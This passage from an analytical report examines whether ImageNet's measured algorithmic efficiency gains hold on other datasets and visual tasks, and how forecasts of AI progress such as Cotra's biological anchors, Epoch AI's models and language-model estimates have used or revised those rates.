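Kornblith and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. Four training choices common in the Inception networks changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. But when the weights were kept fixed, these choices lowered accuracy on the new datasets about as much as replacing the best of the 16 networks with the worst. Fine-tuning removed most of the difference.

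### Why the results disagree

These correlations range from −0.44 to 0.99, and no single factor explains the spread. The amount of data matters, since Kornblith and colleagues found much stronger correlations on the larger datasets when they trained models from scratch. But the X-ray collection is larger than any of their 12 datasets and shows no relation.

The type of image matters more. Designs carry over well to other web photographs, including ImageNot's, but less reliably to medical, satellite and microscope images. Fang and colleagues considered whether their datasets had too few images or classes, but rejected this explanation because they found a strong correlation on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. Their six datasets also differ more from ImageNet than the web datasets do, according to a statistical measure of image similarity.

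Results on CIFAR-10 also depend on which networks a study compares. Tuggener and colleagues found a slightly negative correlation between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 accuracy. Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine designs on CIFAR-10 from scratch and found the same ranking as on ImageNet, apart from differences within the margin of error. Their designs were landmark networks from AlexNet to EfficientNet V2, which span 28 points on ImageNet and differ in fundamental ways. Tuggener and colleagues compared random variations on a single building block, which differ much less, so their order can easily change. The same applies to the networks above 70% in the study by Fang and colleagues, because any correlation weakens when it covers a narrower range. It can still be strong, however. The networks in the study by Kornblith and colleagues spanned only nine points and gave a correlation of 0.86 on the larger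 web datasets.

The lower end of the accuracy range matters most for the 44-fold gain, and the evidence there is fairly favourable. Networks that clearly beat AlexNet on ImageNet also beat it on ImageNot and, with fine-tuning, generally on the practical datasets. The evidence is weaker for gains measured at ResNet-50's accuracy or above, especially on images that do not come from the web.

### From rankings to compute

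Even an identical accuracy ranking on both datasets does not show that an efficiency gain carries over. MobileNet V3 was designed to save computation, but it ranks seventh of the nine designs on both ImageNet and ImageNot, behind the older ResNet-152. The published ImageNot settings specify 90 epochs for AlexNet and 600 for EfficientNet V2-L, which also uses far more compute per image. The ratio of 1.5 between their accuracies therefore compares the networks after training runs that used very different amounts of compute, and does not show how much compute EfficientNet V2-L needed to match AlexNet.

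The efficiency gain G(T, a) could change a great deal without affecting the ranking. With images of the same size, an EfficientNet-b0 epoch would still take half as much compute as an AlexNet epoch, but the number of epochs needed could change. If EfficientNet-b0 needed 8 epochs on ImageNot instead of 4, and AlexNet still needed 90, the gain would be 22-fold. If EfficientNet-b0 needed 20, the gain would be 9-fold. In either case, EfficientNet-b0 could still rank well above AlexNet.

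*94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) allows a rough estimate of efficiency gains on another dataset. It describes a method that reaches 94% accuracy with 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, while the best method of 2011 used 26 times as much to reach 80.5%. The efficiency gain at 80.5% is therefore more than 26-fold over 13 years, and probably much more, since the new method passes that level well before it finishes training. Large gains are not unique to ImageNet, then, but Jordan and others tuned this method specifically for speed on CIFAR-10, so the result does not show that ImageNet's gains carried over.

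Jordan also tested one component on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Training programs usually mirror each image at random, but Jordan's mirrors it every other epoch. In one CIFAR-10 setting, 20 epochs with this change gave the accuracy that would otherwise take about 25. The change also helped on ImageNet when training altered the images only lightly in other ways. Whole networks could be compared the same way, by converting a difference in accuracy into the extra training needed to match it.

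AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, already measures speed on many datasets. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) describes nine tasks, including image classification, speech recognition, translation and medical scan reconstruction. Each task has a fixed network and a target score, and the benchmark records how long an algorithm takes to reach that target. The competition described in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) added randomly drawn variants of the tasks, which makes it harder to succeed by tuning to the standard ones. AlgoPerf measures time rather than operations. Because it keeps the networks fixed, it also leaves out the advances in network design that produced much of the ImageNet gain.

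To test directly whether the efficiency gain holds on other data, researchers would train AlexNet, ResNet-50, ShuffleNet v2 and EfficientNet-b0 from random weights on ImageNot, giving each the same number of tuning runs. They would set the target at AlexNet's final accuracy on ImageNot, score every network on held-out images after each epoch, and count the training operations each needs to reach the target. Dividing AlexNet's count by EfficientNet-b0's would give a gain to compare with the 44-fold gain on ImageNet. Training each network several times would show how much of any difference is due to chance, and a second, slightly lower target would show whether the result depends on the flat end of AlexNet's learning curve. Repeating the test on a large collection of X-rays or satellite images would show whether the gain depends on web photographs.

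G covers only the final training run, so the compute spent on tuning should be counted separately. If a newer method needs 20 trial runs on every new dataset and an older one needs two, much of the saving may disappear for anyone who trains only one model.

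## ImageNet accuracy as a measure of visual ability

Almost every test so far, including those on retrained networks, scores a network on how well it names what a picture shows. Whether a higher score also means better vision depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is taken to measure. A spelling test, for example, can give consistent results and still be a poor measure of how well someone writes.

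On ImageNet, a network assigns each image to one of 1,000 known classes, usually based on an object that fills much of the frame. Because 120 of the classes are dog breeds, a network that recognizes every dog but guesses the breed at random loses almost 12 points of top-1 accuracy. Accuracy doesn't measure whether the network can count the dogs, tell which one is in front or work out what they are doing. The test also contains no objects from outside the 1,000 classes.

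### Two networks with the same score

Suppose two networks each reach 75% accuracy on ImageNet with a quarter of the training compute an older method needs. One has learned which textures and backgrounds go with each class, such as fur and grass for dogs, while the other has learned outlines. Both show a fourfold efficiency gain on ImageNet, because fur and grass predict dogs in its photographs.

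Suppose someone adapts both networks to draw a box around each of three dogs on a shaggy carpet. The second network already has most of the features it needs. The first can detect fur, but the carpet looks like fur too. Its efficiency gain on this task could be far below 4, or undefined if it never matches the older method.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network much like the first one. They altered a ResNet-50 so that it scores small square patches separately and averages the scores, ignoring where each patch was. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, about 0.6% of the image, it reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy. A network can therefore exceed the 79.1% target of the 44-fold measurement without using any information about how the parts of an object fit together. For example, it often recognised the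 tench, a fish that anglers often hold up in photographs, by the anglers' fingers. EfficientNet-b0 may well use larger structures, but its score alone does not show that it does.

### Texture and local shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether networks classify objects by shape or by texture. It used 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The three newer networks are more accurate than AlexNet on ImageNet, but they relied less on shape.

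The preference for texture depends heavily on training. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of random paintings, its share of shape choices rose to 81%. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a rise from 34% to 90% for a ResNet-50 whose training imitated the development of infant vision. A design's efficiency gain therefore need not depend on a preference for texture, even if the usual training produces one.

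*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes that the mixed images measure texture at all. The "textures" also contained colours and pieces of outline, and they covered the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much of their original accuracy people and models kept. They smoothed away texture and disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the squares. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall shape, while a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts.

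| Viewer | Accuracy kept without texture (%) | Without overall shape (%) | Without local shape (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| EfficientNet | 89.2 | 87.0 | 24.0 |
| MobileNetV3 | 76.1 | 79.5 | 21.7 |
| CLIP | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

By this measure, the networks depend mostly on local shape, such as the form of an eye or a wheel. The basic ResNet-50 also seems to need larger structures than the 17-pixel patches of Brendel and Bethge, because it fails when squares about 37 pixels wide are rearranged. But the new edges between the squares may also contribute to this failure, and some modern training methods cut pieces out of images, which may prepare a network for this test.

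Two designs built for efficiency come last in the final column. This suggests that a low-compute design can reach high accuracy while depending on details people don't need. The result may not apply to b0, because the EfficientNet in the table has 30 million weights, several times as many as b0.

### Backgrounds

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) measured how backgrounds influence image classifiers, including EfficientNet-b0. The study grouped ImageNet images into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. Networks trained only on the backgrounds were right 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. For about 35% of the images, a network trained on full images needed the background to classify them correctly.

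Xiao and colleagues also cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other images, either of the same class or of a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures how much a misleading background affects a network.

| Network | ImageNet top-1 (%) | Object on same-class background (%) | Object on random background (%) | Background alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
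| MobileNetV3 | 67.9 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 15.7 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 77.2 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 17.8 |

EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50 have nearly equal ImageNet scores, but random backgrounds lower ResNet-50's accuracy by 6 points and EfficientNet-b0's by almost 12. EfficientNet-b0 is barely better than chance when given only backgrounds, so they seem to disrupt its predictions easily without giving it much useful information.

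EfficientNet-b0 nearly matches ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet while using far less compute. On objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy is 8.5 points lower than ResNet-50's, so its efficiency gain over ResNet-50 at ResNet-50's accuracy would be undefined. The 44-fold gain is over AlexNet, which this comparison doesn't include. The trend across the networks tested is more encouraging. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to make better use of backgrounds, but accuracy on objects with misleading backgrounds rose faster.

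### Whether networks and people make the same mistakes

Two viewers who recognise objects in the same way should find the same pictures hard. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this with error consistency, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two viewers are right with probabilities p and q, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of images equal to

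expected agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two viewers who are each right 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 93%, their error consistency is 0.025/0.095, or about 0.26. A value of 0 means they agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 means they succeed and fail on the same images.

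On the images with conflicting shape and texture, error consistency averaged 0.331 between pairs of people, but was only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50 and 0.080 between people and AlexNet. As models' ImageNet accuracy increased, their error consistency with people did not change on these images or on line drawings, increased on silhouettes, and decreased on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

The networks resembled each other much more closely than they resembled humans. ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.711 with CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate brain. This similarity supports comparing the networks' efficiency, because it suggests that newer networks mostly do the same thing as older ones, but better or with less compute. It also means that networks became more efficient without becoming correspondingly more like human vision.

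A larger study a year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), had more encouraging results. It compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of distorted or restyled images. The best models were at least as accurate as people on most of the sets. Their errors still differed from people's on 12 sets, and higher accuracy did not reduce the difference. On the other five, which included sketches and silhouettes, more accurate models made more human-like errors, as did models trained on much larger datasets.

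Part of the remaining difference may arise because people in these experiments saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, too briefly to take in fine detail. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the images before running a CLIP-type model on them. Blurring raised the model's error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people, and lowered its accuracy by 6 points, to the human level.

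The loss of accuracy was partly unavoidable. A model that makes almost no mistakes cannot share many with people, so the highest possible error consistency falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. Low agreement with people is therefore good evidence that a model uses a different method, but it does little to show that the method is worse.

### Detection and perceptual similarity

ImageNet accuracy predicts performance on many other visual tasks. In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) cite earlier studies that found this for object detection, segmentation and estimating body pose. More accurate networks also predicted recordings from primate brains better, although the link weakened among the most accurate networks. Among high-performing models, the more accurate ones relied more on shape, the reverse of the pattern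 among the four early networks that Geirhos and colleagues compared.

The relation between ImageNet accuracy and visual ability is loose enough that training can override it. In the texture study, Geirhos and colleagues built detectors on four versions of ResNet-50 and tested them on PASCAL VOC, an older detection benchmark.

| Training images | ImageNet top-1 (%) | Detection score (out of 100) |
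|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| Repainted ImageNet | 60.2 | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7 | 75.1 |

The second version is 16 points worse than the first on ImageNet but equally good at detection. The fourth beats the first by 0.6 points on ImageNet and by 4.4 points at detection. A forecaster using only ImageNet would see almost no progress between the first and fourth versions.

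Kumar and colleagues found that a network's perceptual score, which reflects how often it agrees with people about which images look alike, gets worse as ImageNet accuracy rises. People saw a small image patch and two distorted copies, and chose the copy that looked closer to the original. A network makes the same choice by comparing its internal signals for the three patches. Because people disagree with each other, the highest possible score is 73.9. An untrained network scores 64.3.

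AlexNet scored 68.9, ResNet-18 68.5 and EfficientNet-B5 67.2, so the most accurate of the three did worst. Across hundreds of networks trained on small images, the score rose with ImageNet accuracy, peaked when accuracy was between 20% and 40%, and then fell. Kumar and colleagues found no correlation between a network's sensitivity to distortions and its score, which counts against the explanation that good classifiers score lower because they learn to ignore noise and blur.

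Newer designs could still be more efficient at judging similarity, even though scores fall. Some shallow ResNets that stopped training within five epochs beat AlexNet's score, so a newer design might reach that score with little compute and then drop below it with further training. Nobody has measured how soon AlexNet reaches that score. The ResNet example shows that ImageNet accuracy is a bad guide to when to stop training a model for judging similarity.

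### General multimodal models

General-purpose AI models that accept both text and images now do many visual tasks without special training. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) asked several of these models to label ImageNet images from the list of classes. GPT-4o scored 77.2%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 74.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.9%, compared with 90.9% for a specialised classifier. Volkov and colleagues also found that the newer GPT-5.4 scored well below the best specialised network.

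GPT-4o and EfficientNet-b0 have the same ImageNet accuracy, although EfficientNet-b0 can only choose a class. When given questions that broke each task into steps, GPT-4o could also locate objects, outline them and judge which parts of a scene were further away. ImageNet accuracy does not measure these additional abilities. The multimodal models trailed specialised systems on every task, and they were better at identifying things than at judging depth and the angles of surfaces.

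By late 2026 the best models handled most simple visual questions, but not reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of which include an image. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all the models' wrong answers. The two most common kinds were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%), neither of which ImageNet tests.

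Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the 73% does not estimate how often vision causes errors in everyday use. Another AI model assigned the causes, although a second one arrived at nearly the same share. Across all 18 models, visual errors affected about 12% of the answers to questions with images.

The choice of questions does not as easily explain the comparison with people. People were most accurate on the visual questions and least accurate on the mathematical and rule-following ones, while the models showed the opposite order. Longer reasoning also helped much less with vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, the share of groups of four related questions that it answered correctly on every try rose from 55% to 98% in mathematics and rule-following, but only from 67% to 70% in vision.

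Other recent tests point to the same weaknesses. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), 16% of all items were too hard for all eight models, as were 62% of the items that required counting. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models to visual perception. The gap between people and models is largest in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), whose tasks require looking over a picture repeatedly, for example to count its separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1% and the best of six models scored 10.6%, though newer models have since replaced all six.

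*Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026) suggests how good recognition can coexist with poor counting by class. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether a single shape belonged to a given class with 95.9% accuracy, and it counted all the shapes in a scene correctly 96.5% of the time. But it counted the shapes of one class correctly in only 72.0% of scenes. Small recognition errors could produce much of this drop. If a scene held eight shapes and the errors were independent, the chance of judging all eight correctly would be 0.959⁸, or about 72%. ImageNet requires only one judgement per picture, so errors don't accumulate.

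These failures do not show that the efficiency gains of 2012 to 2019 were smaller than reported. AlexNet and EfficientNet-b0 cannot answer such questions without modification, and the multimodal models learned from far more data of a different kind. But the 44-fold figure applies to naming objects. Until someone trains old and new designs on counting or spatial judgement, a forecaster has no basis for assuming that the compute needed for these tasks fell at the same rate.

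## From ImageNet efficiency to a rate of algorithmic progress

The 44-fold gain and the nine-month halving time describe how much less compute it takes to train a network to name objects in one set of photographs. To use either figure as the rate at which AI methods in general improve, a forecaster has to accept five premises:

1. Tuning to the validation images did not inflate the scores of newer methods more than those of older ones.
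2. The efficiency gain holds on other images of the same objects.
3. The gain holds when researchers retrain the methods on other data.
4. Progress in naming objects represents progress in vision.
5. Progress in vision represents progress in AI as a whole.

The evidence is weaker for the later premises, but a forecast may not need all of them. If a gain disappears on line drawings but returns when researchers retrain both methods on drawings, the methods have still improved. Forecasters who can measure progress in language models directly also don't have to infer it from vision.

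### How well each premise stands up

Networks kept nearly the same order on ImageNet-V2, which is strong evidence that tuning did not favour newer methods. Tuning could still have inflated EfficientNet-b0's score, because its designers built on years of selection by scores on the 2012 validation images, while AlexNet came at the start of that process. Correcting for a full point of inflation would probably lower the efficiency gain only from 44-fold to 38-fold.

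The gain probably also holds on new photographs of familiar objects, although nobody has scored a partly trained EfficientNet-b0 on them. On these photographs, the typical shortfall for designs built to save compute was only about one point. Such designs may do worse under other shifts, as SqueezeNet did on corrupted images and EfficientNet-b0 did on misleading backgrounds, but the comparison on misleading backgrounds left out AlexNet.

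The evidence that ImageNet gains carry over when networks are retrained on other datasets is strong for web photographs and weak for medical and satellite images, and nearly all of it concerns accuracy rather than compute. ImageNet accuracy had essentially no relation to performance on chest X-rays, which is the hardest result to reconcile with the premise. Defenders of the premise can reply that flat accuracy scores may hide an efficiency gain, and that on practical datasets most of the improvement came between AlexNet and the networks of the mid-2010s, the range that matters most for the 44-fold figure.

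Only weak evidence supports using object naming as a proxy for vision as a whole. ImageNet does not test counting or spatial judgement, where even the best models of 2026 make many of their mistakes. The usual reply is that batch normalization and residual connections are general techniques. This makes some gain on other visual tasks likely, but does not show how large it would be.

Taken literally, the last premise is false, because measured rates differ widely between fields. Hernandez and Brown also calculated efficiency gains outside vision:

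| Task | Efficiency gain | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, AlexNet's accuracy | 44-fold | about 7 years | 16 months |
| Translation, from Seq2Seq to the transformer | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
| Go, from AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero | 8-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| The video game Dota | 5-fold | 2 months | 25 days |

The figures for Go and Dota each come from one research group improving its own system over a short time, so Hernandez and Brown treat them as a different kind of progress. Translation is the better comparison, and its efficiency doubled more than twice as fast as that of vision. Progress in AI as a whole may therefore be faster than the vision results indicate.

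### Why 44-fold may be too low

Hernandez and Brown consider 44-fold an underestimate, partly because gains in other fields were faster. They put more weight on the fact that a comparison starting from AlexNet leaves out the advances that first make a capability possible. For example, they suggest that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing method, to AlphaGo's level at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo needed. Such advances matter for forecasting new capabilities, but the factor of 1,000 is a guess about an experiment too expensive to run.

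They also list savings from lower-precision arithmetic and fuller use of the chips. Both make training cheaper without reducing the number of operations, so neither counts toward an efficiency gain measured in FLOP.

Hernandez and Brown acknowledge, however, that they had data only for tasks that had attracted heavy investment and on which researchers agreed that progress had been large. Such a sample favours fast-improving tasks.

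They nevertheless combined their result with the growth of the largest training runs, which used 300,000 times more compute in 2018 than in 2012. Multiplying this by the 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective compute", the compute that 2012 methods would have needed for the same results. If half of the 25-fold gain were specific to ImageNet, the increase would still be 3.75-million-fold, or 21.8 doublings instead of 22.8.

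### What tuning to ImageNet would cost

The same logarithmic arithmetic limits how much a smaller efficiency gain would lengthen the doubling time. A 44-fold gain is log₂ 44 ≈ 5.46 doublings, and halving it to 22-fold removes one doubling.

| Gain that is not specific to ImageNet | Doublings in 84 months | Doubling time (months) | Efficiency growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44-fold | 5.46 | 15 | 1.72-fold |
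| 22-fold | 4.46 | 19 | 1.56-fold |
| 11-fold | 3.46 | 24 | 1.41-fold |
| 4.4-fold | 2.14 | 39 | 1.24-fold |

If half of the measured gain came from tuning to ImageNet, the doubling time would be about 19 months. A doubling time of two years would require three quarters of the gain to be spurious, far more than the evidence on overfitting suggests for networks near AlexNet's accuracy. Nobody has measured how much of the gain is lost on very different data, so that loss could be as large as three quarters.

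Other choices matter as much or more. Smoothing the learning-rate schedule changed the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the halving time falls from 7.72 months at 60% accuracy to 5.35 months at 84%. Over 84 months, that difference changes the total gain by a factor of about 28. Their central estimate of nine months implies a gain of about 650-fold over the same period, 15 times the gain Hernandez and Brown measured. The ends of their interval, 25 and 4 months, imply gains of 10-fold and 2 million-fold, so even an 11-fold gain falls within the range.

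The same discount lengthens the doubling time more when the reported gain is smaller, because it removes a larger share of the doublings. At ResNet-50's accuracy, the reported gain is 10-fold, with a doubling time of 17 months. Halving that gain would lengthen the doubling time to 24 months, and label errors alone might explain a loss of that size if accuracy was rising slowly. The effect of the discount also grows with the forecast horizon. Over ten years, a doubling time of 15.4 months gives a 220-fold gain, while one of 18.8 months gives an 83-fold gain.

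### Cotra's slower rate

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" was one of the most influential forecasts to use the ImageNet result. Cotra estimated, partly by comparison with the human brain, how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an economic impact like that of the industrial revolution. She then projected when someone could afford that much compute, given falling hardware prices, rising budgets and better algorithms.

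Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reprints the section on algorithms, where Cotra admits spending less time on this component than on any other. Cotra started from the 16-month halving time and an older survey, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), whose results suggested 13 to 36 months. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (2023), Cotra then assumed slower progress, with a halving time of 2 to 3.5 years. Over 84 months, those halving times correspond to gains of 11-fold and 4-fold, so Cotra in effect assumed between a quarter and an eleventh of the 44-fold gain.

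Cotra's reasons closely match the worries about ImageNet. Image classification is a narrow problem with a clear benchmark that many researchers can optimise directly. Researchers can't optimise directly for transformative AI because nobody has trained such a system, so any efficiency gain has to carry over from other tasks. Transformative AI may also require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control.

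Astral Codex Ten attributes much of the forecast's error to this assumption. It puts Cotra's assumed improvement at 30% a year and the actual one at 200%, or threefold, based on estimates from Epoch AI. Without the discount, the 16-month figure would have given about 68% a year, so the discount accounts for roughly a third of the shortfall, measured in doublings. The rest is the difference between the ImageNet rate and the later estimate. Cotra could have seen a hint of faster progress at the time, since the paper behind the 16-month figure also reported that efficiency in translation doubled every six months.

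Astral Codex Ten says the rates differ because AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target, while frontier AI is a hard one with more room for improvement. That may be right, but vision and language could also progress at different speeds, as the translation result suggests. The faster rate does not refute Cotra's argument either. That rate presumably rests on tests that language-model developers can also optimise directly, so it too could overstate progress towards a system that no benchmark measures.

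Hadshar compared Cotra's inputs with those from a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, expected the compute needed for ImageNet classification to halve every 1.6 years between 2024 and 2030. Using their forecasts moved the model's median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090, but mostly because they expected spending to grow more slowly and hardware prices to fall more slowly. Adjusting their algorithmic rate for the difference between ImageNet and transformative AI had little effect. This small effect is compatible with the later criticism, because 1.6 years is close to Cotra's range, while a threefold yearly improvement means a halving time of under eight months.

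### Later forecasts that use vision

The Direct Approach, a 2023 forecasting model from Epoch AI, explicitly applies a rate of progress from vision to other fields. Its baseline is Erdil and Besiroglu's rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a 2.5-fold annual improvement, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775 orders of magnitude.

The model multiplies this baseline by a "domain transfer multiplier", which allows for faster or slower progress in potentially transformative systems than in vision. The multiplier's values come from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. The distribution in the appendix has a median of 0.66 and an 80% range of about 0.35 to 1.24. At the median, the rate falls to 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, or a halving time of about 14 months. The model also caps the total improvement, at a median of roughly 160,000-fold, and slows progress as the total approaches the cap.

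Both Cotra and Epoch AI's staff thus expected progress towards transformative AI to be slower than progress in vision. The multiplier usefully makes this judgement explicit and gives it a range, but a staff poll is weak evidence for how large the multiplier should be. With its default settings, the model gave a 57% chance that enough compute for transformative AI would be available by 2030.

Tadepalli relies on vision much less. The model takes a weighted average of four yearly rates of efficiency growth, measured in natural logarithms. A rate of 1.17, based on the falling price of running language models at a fixed score on a science test, gets half the weight. The other three get a sixth each: 0.99 from language-model training, 0.09 from the part of language progress that does not depend on scale, and 0.92 from ImageNet. The result is 0.92.

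In this model, AI research can keep accelerating on fixed chips and staff only if efficiency grows faster than research effort. Tadepalli puts the growth rate of research effort at 0.86 a year. The central estimate of the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth is 1.07, just above the required 1. If tuning accounted for half of a 44-fold gain, the ImageNet rate would fall by 18% and the ratio to about 1.03. If it accounted for three quarters, the ratio would be almost exactly 1. But the 95% interval, 0.45 to 2.52, is so wide that either correction would hardly change the conclusion.

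### Language models and the effect of scale

Direct estimates for language models remove the need to extrapolate from vision, but they raise other problems. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied a statistical approach like Erdil and Besiroglu's to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Tadepalli reports its result as a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is close to the nine months for vision, which is some evidence that the two fields progress at similar rates. But the two studies also use similar methods, so they may share biases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on a 2024 study for its range of 2- to 6-fold a year.

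Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced this progress. Their latest reconstruction accounts for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes 352-fold, a better balance between model size and training data 3.7-fold, and everything else they included 2.6-fold. The two largest contributions depend on the size of the training run, and at 10¹⁶ FLOP the total gain might be only 20-fold. That is less than the 32-fold gain expected from ten years of Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips.

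If vision methods behave the same way, a gain measured at AlexNet's small scale could greatly understate the gain in large training runs. But the experiments cover only language, and most of the effect comes from one design change.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network processes each input. The transformers' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it is always twice that of an ordinary transformer, so against that baseline the growth rate is zero. Similarly, efficiency could rise steeply relative to AlexNet without any recent improvement over a more modern network.

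Their experiments also give a reason not to estimate the combined benefit of separate inventions by multiplying their individual gains. Doing so predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the combined changes gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic progress depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. In their model, halving the growth rate of research compute also halves the rate of algorithmic progress. They estimate that past algorithmic progress was about 3.5-fold a year, but a forecaster who accepts their model should not extend that rate into a period when research compute grows more slowly.

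### Pooling many tests

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reduces the dependence on any one test by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It assumes that

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b describes how sharply scores rise with capability. As before, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The fit uses 1,324 scores, and a model does not need to have taken every test.

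A second equation relates capability to training compute F:

C_m = k × ln F + q

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and q (b in the paper) is the quality of the model's methods. Models of different sizes within a LLaMA family share a training recipe, and comparing them gives an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

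The range is 1-fold to 50-fold, mainly because k is uncertain. The LLaMA 2 models alone give a 4-fold gain, and the LLaMA 3.1 models give a 20-fold gain. The calculation also assumes that gains do not depend on scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found that they do.

Pooling works well against the quirks of a single test. For example, Claude models score higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that uses images, and the combined scale averages out these differences. The combined scale also predicted the length of software tasks that models could complete, with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. But pooling cannot remove a bias that affects most of the tests. If developers tune their models to public benchmarks, capability appears to rise on all of them. If a fifth of the yearly rise in q came from such tuning, the true gain would be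 about 4-fold instead of 6-fold.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, show that measured progress depends on the test. They analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, separating progress shared by the whole field from the advantages of particular developers. Shared progress was 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 11-fold on a set of difficult mathematics problems. This is about 3.5-fold and 4.4-fold a year, measured between the midpoints of their first and last periods. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics.

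The choice of models makes a much larger difference. The compute of the smallest model able to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers, and about 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included smaller developers. Record-holders improve faster than the field because each record also reflects one developer's skill, data or luck. The models in the 44-fold ImageNet series are also record-holders.

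This may help explain the highest recent estimates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls 60-fold a year, or 16-fold using the median of its trends. Its forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

| Estimate | Basis | Fall in compute per year |
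|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | ImageNet, retrained networks | 1.7-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet, published results | 2.5-fold (1.4 to 8) |
| Ho and colleagues | 231 language models | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, reconstructed from experiments | 2.1-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of tasks models can complete | 3.5-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro; mathematics | 3.5-fold; 4.4-fold |
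| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 38 benchmarks | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Matching an existing capability | 16- or 60-fold |

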